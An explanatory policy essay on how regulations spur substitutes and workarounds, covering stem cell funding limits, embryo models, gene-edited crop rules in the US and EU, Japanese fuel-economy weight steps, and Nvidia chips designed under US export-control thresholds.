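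For some work, iPS cells were better than embryonic stem cells from the start. To make an embryonic line that carries a disease, a researcher needs an embryo that a fertility clinic has tested for it. Clinics could test for cystic fibrosis but not for complex conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. A researcher can instead make iPS cells by reprogramming skin cells from a patient who already has the condition. iPS cells are least suited to studying the earliest human development, because a reprogrammed adult cell may not be a reliable guide to it.

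The long-term trend favors iPS cells. NIH (2026) reports that its support for embryonic stem cell research has roughly levelled off since 2019, while its support for human iPS cell research has risen steadily. Laboratories have also submitted fewer new embryonic lines, and NIH last approved one in December 2023. But NIH still supports embryonic research, and researchers seem to have expanded mainly into iPS cells while continuing to use a set of embryonic lines they know well.

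### Why the 2001 limits fell anyway

Obama ordered an end to Bush's funding limits in March 2009. Under the guidelines NIH issued that July, researchers could use federal money to study stem cell lines from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, no matter when the lines were derived, if the donors had given proper consent. Lines from cloned embryos or from embryos created for research remained ineligible.

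iPS cells did not keep the limits in place, partly because they were so new. In 2009 nobody knew how valuable they would be, and researchers needed embryonic cells to find out. Obama had also promised during his campaign to lift the limits, and the two parties had taken opposite positions on the issue in 2008. Voters who saw nothing wrong with using surplus embryos had little reason to accept even a small scientific loss.

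Dickey-Wicker stayed in force because a president cannot cancel a law by executive order. It was also easier for researchers to work under, because they could use federal grants to study a line once somebody else had paid to derive it.

Two adult stem cell researchers, the Christian Medical Association and an embryo adoption agency sued to stop the new funding. They argued that funding research on embryonic stem cells amounted to funding the destruction of embryos. In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, found their case strong enough to order a halt to the funding. An appeals court suspended his order and then reversed it 2–1 in April 2011, and Lamberth ruled for NIH that July. The plaintiffs had also claimed that embryonic research took federal money away from other stem cell work. Like the makers of CFC substitutes, researchers in a competing field stood to gain from a restriction,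 whatever their moral views. Scott and colleagues found no sign that embryonic research drew funds away from iPS cells, but their finding does not show whether it drew funds away from adult stem cell research.

The 2009 rules also restricted some cell lines that researchers were already using. Harvard's HUES9 line turns readily into nerve cells, and researchers with state or private funding had built projects around it. Its donors had consented only to diabetes research, so NIH limited the line to that use. One young scientist told Owen-Smith and colleagues that she had invested heavily in HUES9 and would not do so with another line.

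Reprogramming still raises problems of consent, because an iPS line carries the genome of a living donor. Hyun asks whether researchers should contact donors again if they discover a health risk, and what share donors should have in any profits. Reprogramming therefore shifts some harm to donors, though this harm is smaller and more familiar than the one the funding limits addressed.

### Treatments from both kinds of cell

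On March 6, 2026, Japan's health ministry conditionally approved the first two iPS treatments for sale, according to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). One, Cuorips' ReHeart, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. Sumitomo Pharma's *Announcement on the Approval for Manufacturing and Marketing Authorization* (2026) describes the other, Amchepry, as a treatment for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. It consists of immature nerve cells that can develop into the dopamine-producing cells that patients lose.

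The approvals let the companies sell the treatments early, while they collect more evidence. The Medicine Maker's *Clinical Report* notes that each product's initial trial had fewer than ten patients, too few to establish how well it works or to detect any but the most common side effects.

Treatments made from embryonic cells have gone further in conventional testing. By 2011, American regulators had allowed trials for spinal cord injury and two causes of blindness. In April 2026 the International Society for Stem Cell Research listed Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy among the targets of Phase III trials, the large trials that usually precede full approval. The epilepsy trial had not yet begun, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. In a smaller study of the diabetes treatment,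 published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, 10 of the 12 patients who received a full dose no longer needed insulin after a year.

Both kinds of cell are therefore in use against Parkinson's disease, but a company cannot easily switch from one to the other halfway through development. The University of California Office of the President's *UC Response to NIH Pause on New Submissions* (2026) argues that manufacturing methods and safety tests rest on years of experience with particular embryonic lines. Adopting a substitute late may be expensive, even if choosing it at the start would have cost the developer little.

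### The substitute becomes a reason for new limits

In January 2026 NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, the list of lines that researchers can study with federal money. The 503 lines already on the list remain eligible. NIH called the pause temporary and asked for comments by April 24 on where other cells could replace embryonic ones. In the accompanying press release, NIH (2026) named iPS cells as a possible replacement, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, spoke of a duty to "move beyond practices becoming obsolete."

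Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) describes a letter in which 23 members of Congress opposed to embryo research asked NIH to permanently stop accepting new embryonic stem cell lines and to end all funding for embryonic stem cell research. The signatories, including Roger Wicker, after whom the 1996 amendment is partly named, said NIH had spent over $1.2 billion on this research between 2021 and 2024. They described iPS cells, adult stem cells and umbilical cord blood as ethical alternatives that also work better. Adult and cord blood cells do have a much longer record as treatments, especially for blood diseases. But most of them can produce only a few types of cell, so that record doesn't show that they can replace the dopamine-producing cells of a Parkinson's patient.

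The ISSCR replied that iPS cells still depend on embryonic ones as a benchmark. It also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed," because Dickey-Wicker already bars federal funding for deriving lines. That argument is persuasive for the 503 existing lines, whose embryos have already been destroyed, but less so for new ones, because a privately funded laboratory has more reason to derive a line if federally funded researchers will be able to use it. Bush's cut-off date rested on the same reasoning. But submissions are already so low that the pause can't be preventing much of the harm it targets.

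The University of California did not rule out moving away from embryonic cells, but it asked NIH to first define what would count as equivalent to them, using existing embryonic lines as the reference, and to let current projects finish. A benchmark needs only well-studied lines, so people who accept the old lines but object to new ones could accept that condition, though it would not satisfy the legislators who want all the funding to end.

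### When stem cells begin to resemble embryos

Stem cell research has since revived the dispute over embryo research that iPS cells seemed to let scientists avoid. Biologists can get pluripotent cells to organize themselves into embryo models, structures that imitate some or all of an early embryo but are made without an egg or sperm. In 2021 a team at Monash University in Australia reprogrammed skin cells into structures resembling five-day embryos. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models, partly from iPS cells, with the main features of a 14-day embryo, including the tissues that would form the placenta and yolk sac.

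Many countries follow a 14-day rule, which forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory past that age. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the rule in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about 14 or 15 days. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a definite individual. The limit had little practical effect until 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

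Counting days makes sense for an embryo that starts with fertilization, but Hanna's models reached the 14-day stage in about eight days because they began with stem cells and skipped the earliest steps. If a regulator counts days in the dish, such a model could develop past the stage the rule was meant to protect well before day 14. If the regulator looks for the primitive streak instead, a model might reach the limit sooner, or never reach it if researchers design it to lack that structure.

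Regulators also have to decide whether a model is an embryo. Australian authorities ruled that the Monash structures were embryos under Australian law, so making them required a license. Britain has treated models as outside its embryo law and relied on a voluntary code from 2024. In the United States, the Dickey-Wicker wording in a 2026 spending bill before Congress covers any organism made by any method from human eggs, sperm or diploid cells. Skin cells and iPS cells are diploid, which means they carry two sets of chromosomes. A model made from them could fall under the ban if it is an "organism," which the bill does not define.

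Researchers want embryo models so that they can study miscarriage and early development without using embryos. The more closely a model resembles an embryo, the more useful it is as a substitute, but the stronger the case for giving it the same protection. A model without the tissues needed to implant avoids much of this problem, but researchers can learn less from it.

Nicolas Rivron and other biologists proposed in 2023 that the law should define an embryo by its potential to form a fetus, however it came into being. Nobody can ethically test that potential in a woman's womb. Researchers in China tested it in monkeys the same year by transferring monkey embryo models into eight females. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted. In 2025 the ISSCR revised its guidelines to require oversight of every three-dimensional human embryo model and to forbid researchers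 from growing one to the point where it might survive as a baby. The guidelines also forbid placing one in a human or animal womb.

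## How did gene editing take crops outside GMO rules?

Gene editing lets a breeder change a few letters of a crop's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. Governments began writing rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in the 1980s, when modifying a plant nearly always meant adding such a gene. In the United States, many edited crops fell outside the rules because of how a 1987 regulation defined its scope. In the European Union, a court ruled in 2018 that the GMO rules covered edited crops, but a regulation adopted in June 2026 will exempt many of them.

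Whether this makes edited crops a substitute or a workaround depends on what harm the GMO rules are meant to prevent. Some people want protection from untested biological risks, while others want to know which foods come from a laboratory and be able to refuse them.

### Foreign genes and small edits

A transgenic crop carries a gene from a species it could not breed with. Many maize varieties, for example, contain a gene that comes from a soil bacterium and makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Maize does not naturally have that gene, so a laboratory can test a shipment for it.

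The best-known editing tool is CRISPR. A researcher supplies a plant cell with a cutting protein, usually Cas9, and a strand of RNA that matches the target gene. The RNA guides the protein to the gene, and the protein cuts the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often drops or adds a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. Researchers often deliver the tool by inserting the gene for Cas9 into the plant's DNA. They then breed the plant and keep offspring that inherited the edit but not the Cas9 gene.

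A small edit can produce the same DNA as a natural mutation. Plants mutate by chance in every generation, and any given letter of wheat DNA almost certainly changes in some field each year. A laboratory can detect a missing letter but can't tell from the sequence whether editing or chance removed it. The new EU regulation *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) accepts this point in its preamble, citing the EU's network of GMO laboratories.

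Breeders also cause mutations deliberately. For decades they have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which alter DNA at random in many places, and kept the few plants that proved useful. Most GMO rules in the United States and the European Union don't apply to these plants.

### The American plant-pest trigger

In 1986 the US government decided to regulate engineered crops under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) gave its share of the work to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which had authority over plant pests (organisms that injure plants). From 1987, APHIS regulated an engineered plant if any of its new DNA came from a plant pest, or if a plant pest was used to carry the DNA into it.

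The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that the rules covered most engineered plants at the time because the main technique used plant-pest material. Researchers used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumors in plants by inserting its own DNA into them. They replaced the tumor genes with the gene they wanted.

Official American policy was to regulate products by their characteristics, regardless of how they were made. But whether APHIS regulated a plant depended on the breeder's tools, so a breeder who avoided plant-pest DNA could avoid the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the "Am I Regulated?" procedure. A developer writes to APHIS describing the organism, and if APHIS agrees that it does not meet the rule's definition, the rule does not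 apply. In its slides for the *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026), APHIS calls the process voluntary and stresses that it is "not a risk assessment."

Plants could fall outside the plant-pest rule without gene editing. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn-care company Scotts that the rule gave the agency no authority over a transgenic bluegrass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The grass's new genes came from other plants, and Scotts had shot them into the cells on tiny metal particles instead of using *Agrobacterium*.

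Editing made the route much easier to use, because a breeder could produce a valuable trait without leaving any new DNA in the plant. The best-known case is a white button mushroom. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from one of the six genes for polyphenol oxidase, the enzyme that turns mushrooms brown. The edit reduced the enzyme's activity by about 30%, so the mushrooms kept their color longer. Yang wrote to APHIS in October 2015. In April 2016 the agency replied that the mushroom contained no foreign DNA, that APHIS had no reason to consider it a plant pest, and that the rule did not apply.

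The Canadian company Okanagan Specialty Fruits had used older methods to make an apple with nearly the same trait. It switched off the same kind of enzyme by inserting extra copies of apple DNA. Because it used *Agrobacterium* and some DNA from a plant virus, the company had to petition APHIS to release the apple from regulation, which took from 2010 to 2015, compared with about six months for Yang.

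Nobody had shown that the slow-browning mushroom or the slow-browning apple would injure plants. The rule's trigger delayed the apple and released the mushroom for reasons unrelated to that harm. The bluegrass gave more reason for concern, because a grass that survives weedkiller could become a weed. The rule didn't address this, the plant's main risk, and the grass escaped regulation on the same grounds as the mushroom.

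### The 2020 rule and its annulment

APHIS spent more than fifteen years trying to replace the trigger. A 2008 proposal attracted more than 88,000 comments, and the agency withdrew it in 2015. It issued another in 2017 and withdrew it within ten months. Both would have let APHIS assess engineered plants as possible weeds as well as pests. In 2017 the agency said looking only at pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks."

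APHIS's final rule, adopted in May 2020, shifted attention from the method to the plant's new trait and how that trait worked. It did not add weeds as a trigger. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, as well as plants with the same combination of plant and trait as those APHIS had already judged safe. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt and could ask APHIS to confirm it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight." Grain traders wanted more transparency because they feared that foreign buyers would reject shipments.

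Farm and environmental groups sued over the rule. In December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, struck it down because he found that APHIS had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024). One plaintiff, quoted in Organic & Non-GMO Insights' *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules* (2024), objected that the industry could "determine the approval of their patented products."

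The victory loosened the rules in one respect. Annulling the 2020 rule restored the old one, so a developer could again write to APHIS and point out that a plant contained nothing from a plant pest. The 2020 rule applied to engineered plants whether or not they contained plant-pest DNA, and for most of the time it was in force, its exemptions for edits covered only single changes. A plant with several edits could therefore need a review under the 2020 rule but may need none under the restored one.

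Developers of edited crops quickly returned to the old inquiry process. APHIS answered 69 inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, about four-fifths of which appear to have involved edited organisms. It took 28 days on average, compared with a historical average of 190. It had answered 168 in the decade to 2020, including 85 in the final year of that period, probably because developers wanted a letter before the rules changed. Exemptions that APHIS had confirmed under the annulled rule remain valid, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

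The annulment hurt developers of transgenic crops more, because they again have to petition for each new "transformation event" (each separate insertion of a gene), even if APHIS has already cleared the same gene in the same crop. In *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, Bergeson (2026) reports that one such petition, for an engineered corn, was open for comment in November 2026.

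More changes are likely. In June 2026 APHIS sent the White House an interim rule that would spare developers repeat reviews and exempt some products that the Environmental Protection Agency already regulates, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). A month earlier, USDA had asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether it should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. A reply posted by the Weed Science Society of America, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), urged APHIS to keep a separate system based on risk.

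### Europe closes the route

The EU's GMO directive of 2001 covered any organism whose DNA people had altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. It exempted plants made by mutagenesis, in which breeders deliberately cause mutations. When researchers began to edit genes, developers could argue that editing was a more precise kind of mutagenesis.

A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, challenged this reading. On July 25, 2018, the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly been developed since 2001. Wheat with a useful mutation produced by gamma rays was exempt, even though the rays also caused many unknown mutations, but wheat given only the useful mutation with CRISPR needed full approval as a GMO. Approval can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food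 Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

The ruling kept gene-edited crops under the GMO rules, but officials had trouble enforcing it. If imported grain contained a small edit that could also occur naturally, no test would prove that the importer had broken the law. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit gene-edited plants, and it proposed a new law in 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a text in December 2025. The Parliament approved it without amendment on June 17, 2026.

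### What the new regulation allows

The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the plant's own species or another species that breeders can cross with it, including by advanced methods.

Category 1 plants are exempt from the GMO rules. A plant in this category made by targeted mutagenesis may have pieces of up to 20 DNA letters added or replaced, and deletions of any length, with no more than three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. A cisgenic plant may have longer pieces from the gene pool, provided they don't interrupt one of its own genes or the resulting combination already exists in that pool. Both kinds are limited to a total of 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. On a plain reading, that permits 40 changes in a tomato, which has two sets, and 120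 in bread wheat, which has six.

An edited plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. Edited plants that don't qualify for category 1 go into category 2 and remain under the GMO rules, with some adjustments. Transgenic plants stay entirely under the old rules.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Criteria only | Risk assessment and authorization | Risk assessment and authorization |
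| Label on food | None required | GMO | GMO |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GMO | GMO |
| Use in organic farming | Banned, but unavoidable traces allowed | Banned | Banned |
| National ban on growing it | No opt-out | Allowed | Allowed |

Developers can still patent edited plants. Applicants for category 1 status must list any patents they know of in a public database, and patent holders who apply must declare whether they will license them on fair terms. Nobody verifies these statements. The Commission must also oversee a voluntary code of conduct and study how patents affect breeders and farmers, and it can propose legislation if it finds problems. Bosse (2026), in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*, reports that MEPs rejected late attempts to reopen the issue. IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic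 Techniques* (2026) notes that some MEPs remain concerned that the law leaves unclear whether companies can patent genetic traits.

The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, edited plants remain GMOs. Yang's mushroom would remain one even after that date, because the regulation covers only plants and mushrooms are fungi.

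Breeders could also exceed the limit of 20 changes per chromosome set by crossing edited plants. Offspring of category 1 plants keep that status without another check, even if both parents were edited. A breeder could therefore make the full 20 changes in one line and 20 different ones in another, then combine them by crossing. Legislators accepted this because breeders combine traits by crossing in ordinary varieties too.

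### Should the same plant face the same rule?

Supporters of the change argue that any danger comes from the plant itself, not from how it was made. Two plants with identical DNA will be equally nutritious, allergenic and likely to become weeds, so a regulator has no safety reason to approve one and hold back the other. If anything, the old rules were stricter on gene editing than on radiation, which is less predictable because it scatters mutations across the genome. USDA says that decades of assessing engineered plants and microbes have revealed no risks materially different from those of conventional ones.

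They also argue that expensive approval favors large companies. From 1992 to 2020, major biotechnology firms submitted 75% of American petitions to deregulate engineered plants. Under the 2020 rule, which made review cheaper, small and medium-sized firms submitted 80% of requests and the major firms 8%. Gene editing was also becoming cheaper in those years, so the rule doesn't explain the whole shift. Still, a university with a disease-resistant minor crop can hardly spend €10 million on approval. The trade group Euroseeds (2026) says that uncertainty over the law stalled European investment while other countries adapted their rules.

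Opponents say legislators redefined plants made by genetic modification as equivalent to conventional ones and dropped the safety assessment on that basis. Checking a plant against the category 1 criteria involves no risk assessment, as the regulation states. The number and size of genetic changes are poor guides to their effects, because changing a single DNA letter can alter what a plant produces, while a long deletion may do nothing. Although almost any single edit could occur naturally, 20 chosen edits would practically never occur together by chance.

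Their other objection is about choice. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* quotes Luigi Tozzi of the consumer group SAFE, who warns of "invisible and undetectable" plants. People who avoid edited food because of how companies make it or who owns the patents won't be reassured that it has the same DNA as other food. Organic farmers must keep edited plants out of their production but may have no test to detect them. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also fear that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies.

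The first argument is convincing about safety for small, well-understood edits, but less so near the upper limit of the criteria, where the claim that a conventional breeder *could* have produced the plant is mostly theoretical. The legislators also applied the principle inconsistently. They excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1 because growing them can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, a problem they say arises "regardless of the breeding technique." Yet a breeder who produces the same tolerance with chemical mutagenesis still avoids the GMO rules.

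Being unable to detect small edits also doesn't justify dropping the food label. The EU requires egg producers to state how they keep their hens, even though the eggs may look and taste alike, and inspectors check farms and records. The new regulation already requires such a record for edited seed, but only until the seed reaches the farmer. Extending the requirement to food would mean keeping edited grain separate from other grain all the way to the shop, which would cost money. Legislators chose to avoid that cost, which mainly hurts the people who wanted the label.

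A category 1 plant is a substitute if the concern is untested foreign genes, but a workaround approved by legislators if the objection is to unlabelled genetic modification. Patents could also shift harm to breeders who once used competitors' varieties freely, because they might need a license for an edited trait.

### How many edited crops have reached the market?

There is no official list of the edited crops on sale. The American system can't produce one because developers don't have to tell APHIS about plants that fall outside its rule. Between 2011 and 2025 the agency answered 336 inquiries and requests to confirm exemptions, but some of these concerned transgenic plants and microbes, and an answer doesn't mean the product went on sale.

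Few gene-edited crop products are known to have reached the market. Calyxt, an American company, began selling oil from an edited soybean in 2019. In 2021, Sanatech Seed introduced a tomato in Japan that contains more GABA, a compound that may lower blood pressure. Pairwise introduced less-bitter mustard greens in the United States in 2023. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize as available or in advanced development outside the EU, but does not identify which are on sale.

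There are hundreds of letters but only a handful of familiar products, which suggests that regulation was only one obstacle. Developers still need years to breed an edit into varieties that farmers want, and they need buyers. Calyxt struggled commercially and merged with another company in 2023. Exporters also had reason to avoid edited grain while Europe treated it as a GMO, so the change in EU law may help American developers as well as European ones.

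### Will the old GMO rules become harder to change?

The new law weakens the GMO regime by reducing the number of plants it covers. For category 2 plants, it also lets regulators ask for less data, waive environmental monitoring where it seems unnecessary, and make authorizations indefinite after their first renewal. Reformers could later ask why transgenic crops should not get the same treatment. USDA's finding about risk covers engineered plants generally, so anyone who relies on it to defend edited crops will find it hard to explain why it shouldn't also apply to transgenic ones.

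But for transgenic crops, the law seems more likely to entrench the old rules. Its preamble says there is "no indication" that the requirements for these crops need to change. Many breeders who wanted reform can now get what they need without transgenic crops. For example, a company may be able to protect potatoes from blight by inserting a resistance gene from a wild potato and qualify for category 1. It would then have less reason to fund a campaign for transgenic potatoes. AgNavigator reports that a coalition of 30 farm and food organizations, including Euroseeds and the pesticide industry's CropLife Europe, welcomed the law as balanced. Opponents of GMOs still have the same reasons to defend the remaining rules.

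EU farmers have little at stake in those rules because they grow only one transgenic crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Some competing varieties elsewhere have traits that editing can't easily copy, because no plant in the maize gene pool makes the bacterial insecticide. The companies that sell these varieties still have a motive to seek reform, but they would have fewer allies. They would also be defending insecticidal and herbicide-tolerant crops, which legislators excluded from category 1 even when breeders make them by editing.

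The United States gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Edited crops have had an easy route to exemption there for a decade, and APHIS is still trying to reduce the regulatory burden on transgenic ones. But most American corn, soybean and cotton acreage is already transgenic, so farmers and their suppliers gain directly from lighter rules. The prediction will be easier to judge in Europe after 2028, when breeders can use category 1 and seed companies must decide whether transgenic reform is still worth campaigning for.

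## What happens when products are redesigned to fit under a numerical limit?

Once Europe's new crop rules apply in 2028, breeders will be able to plan gene edits around a limit of 20 changes per set of chromosomes. Chip designers already plan around a numerical limit. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China based on their measured performance, and Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed new ones to fall just under the limit.

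The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the controls are meant to hinder China's development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, including through AI. Because the same chips can train a weapons system or a shopping assistant, BIS restricts chips fast enough to train advanced models, regardless of their intended use.

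A chip slightly above a numerical limit needs a license that BIS will probably refuse, while a nearly identical chip slightly below it can be sold to any ordinary customer. A designer who can get under the limit by giving up something buyers hardly miss therefore gains access to a whole market. Limits on training compute would create the same incentive.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Manufacturers respond strongly to numerical limits, as Japan's fuel-economy rules show. The targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 km per liter for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. Each company had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so it could get closer to compliance by making a car heavy enough to qualify for a lower target.

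Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They sorted the models into 10-kg groups and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps. The curve estimated how many models there would have been at each weight without the steps. At 1,520 kg they found 285 more models than the curve predicted, or nearly four times the expected number.

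They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights. That makes it very hard to attribute the clusters to engineering or buyers' tastes.

The added weight undermined the rule's purpose because heavier cars burn more fuel. It also shifted harm to people outside the car, who are more likely to die if a heavier vehicle hits them. Ito and Sallee put this cost at about $2,000 per affected car, or $1 billion a year if 10% of the 5 million cars sold annually were affected. The total is rough because they counted models, not sales, and the heavier models may sell better or worse than average.

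The steps were meant to spare makers of large cars from much higher costs than their competitors. Ito and Sallee argue that a single target, with tradable credits for companies that beat it, would do this better without rewarding added weight.

### The A800 and the H800

The American controls of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which have to keep sharing their results.

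Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, scored 4,992 and had an interconnect of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut the interconnect to 400 GB/s, kept the processing speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same to its much faster H100, cutting the interconnect from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800.

The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls. That was long enough for the Chinese company DeepSeek to obtain the chips it used to train V3, the model underlying its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers wrote software that reduced the traffic between chips and scheduled much of the rest during calculations, so the slower interconnect caused less delay.

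For this purpose the H800 was a workaround in the plainest sense, though DeepSeek needed skilled engineers to make up for the slower interconnect.

### Performance and density

In October 2023 BIS rewrote the test. As Export Compliance Daily reports, the agency wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI." It dropped interconnect bandwidth and adopted two other measures:

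- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each number the chip processes
- Performance density = TPP ÷ the chip's area in square millimeters

A chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits puts both on the same scale. If the results differ, the highest one applies. The area includes only circuits made with advanced transistors.

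The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its area is 814 mm², so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. The new limits for data-center chips worked as follows.

| TPP | Density at which the controls applied |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | None |

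The H100 and H800 were far over the limit, and the A800 was slightly over it. Nvidia then prepared the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the point where a stricter density limit would apply. Its density is 2.9, under the 3.2 allowed.

In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described the H20 and two smaller chips as "perfectly straddling the line." When they published on November 9, eight days before the new rule took effect, Nvidia already had samples. Nvidia soon made a similar change to a gaming card, reducing the TPP from about 5,280 in the RTX 4090 to about 4,710 in the version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

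| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 had the full interconnect speed again because BIS no longer measured it. But its processing performance was 85% lower than the H100's, a far greater loss than the H800's.

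The density limit also affected the H20's design. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. Under a limit on TPP alone, Nvidia could have divided a powerful design into several small chips that each passed. Instead, it kept the H20's density low by using a processor as large as the H100's and disabling much of it. With the same performance on less than 740 mm², the H20 would have exceeded the limit. Nvidia pays for the unused silicon mainly to satisfy a formula, as Japanese carmakers do for extra weight.

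### Why a slower chip could answer faster

A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations per parameter. When the chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time waiting for data. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, and neither of the 2023 measures covered bandwidth.

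If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so those are the most tokens per second that each chip could produce for one user. The H20 is therefore 19% faster, which matches the advantage of about 20% that Patel and colleagues and IFP both give for inference. At that speed, the H20 would use less than 3% of its processing capacity.

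The H20 is faster than the H100 for only some inference. It loses its lead when it serves many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once for all their requests, but every request adds more arithmetic. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous requests. This calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, and counting it would help the H20. The H100 is also faster at processing a long prompt, because a chip can work on all the words together.

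In 2023 this gap in the rule looked less serious, because frontier development depended mainly on training. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it reason longer before it answers. They also run existing models to produce training data, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. These methods all require a lot of inference, so the H20 became more useful for the work that BIS wanted to slow, even though neither the chip nor the limit had changed.

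By early 2025 Chinese companies had roughly a million H20s, according to IFP, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for $16 billion. IFP thinks Tencent may have used H20s to train a model called Hunyuan-Large. A separate rule barred exports of such chips for use in supercomputers above a certain size. To comply, the three companies would have had to split their order among nearly 500 data centers. IFP concluded that they would probably break the rule, which is reasonable given the size of the order but not proven.

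### The H200 was not a workaround

In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to get a license to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the government reversed course three months later. By then China had less interest in the chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators banned its import, apparently to promote domestic alternatives.

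On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the U.S. government received 25% of the proceeds, as JD Supra recounts. Nvidia had not redesigned the H200 to fit under any limit, so the decision is not evidence that engineers can design around one. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and its TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 at which the controls apply to any data-center chip. (IFP's figure of "almost 10x" fits a comparison with 1,600, the lowest TPP at which a chip can be covered.) Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

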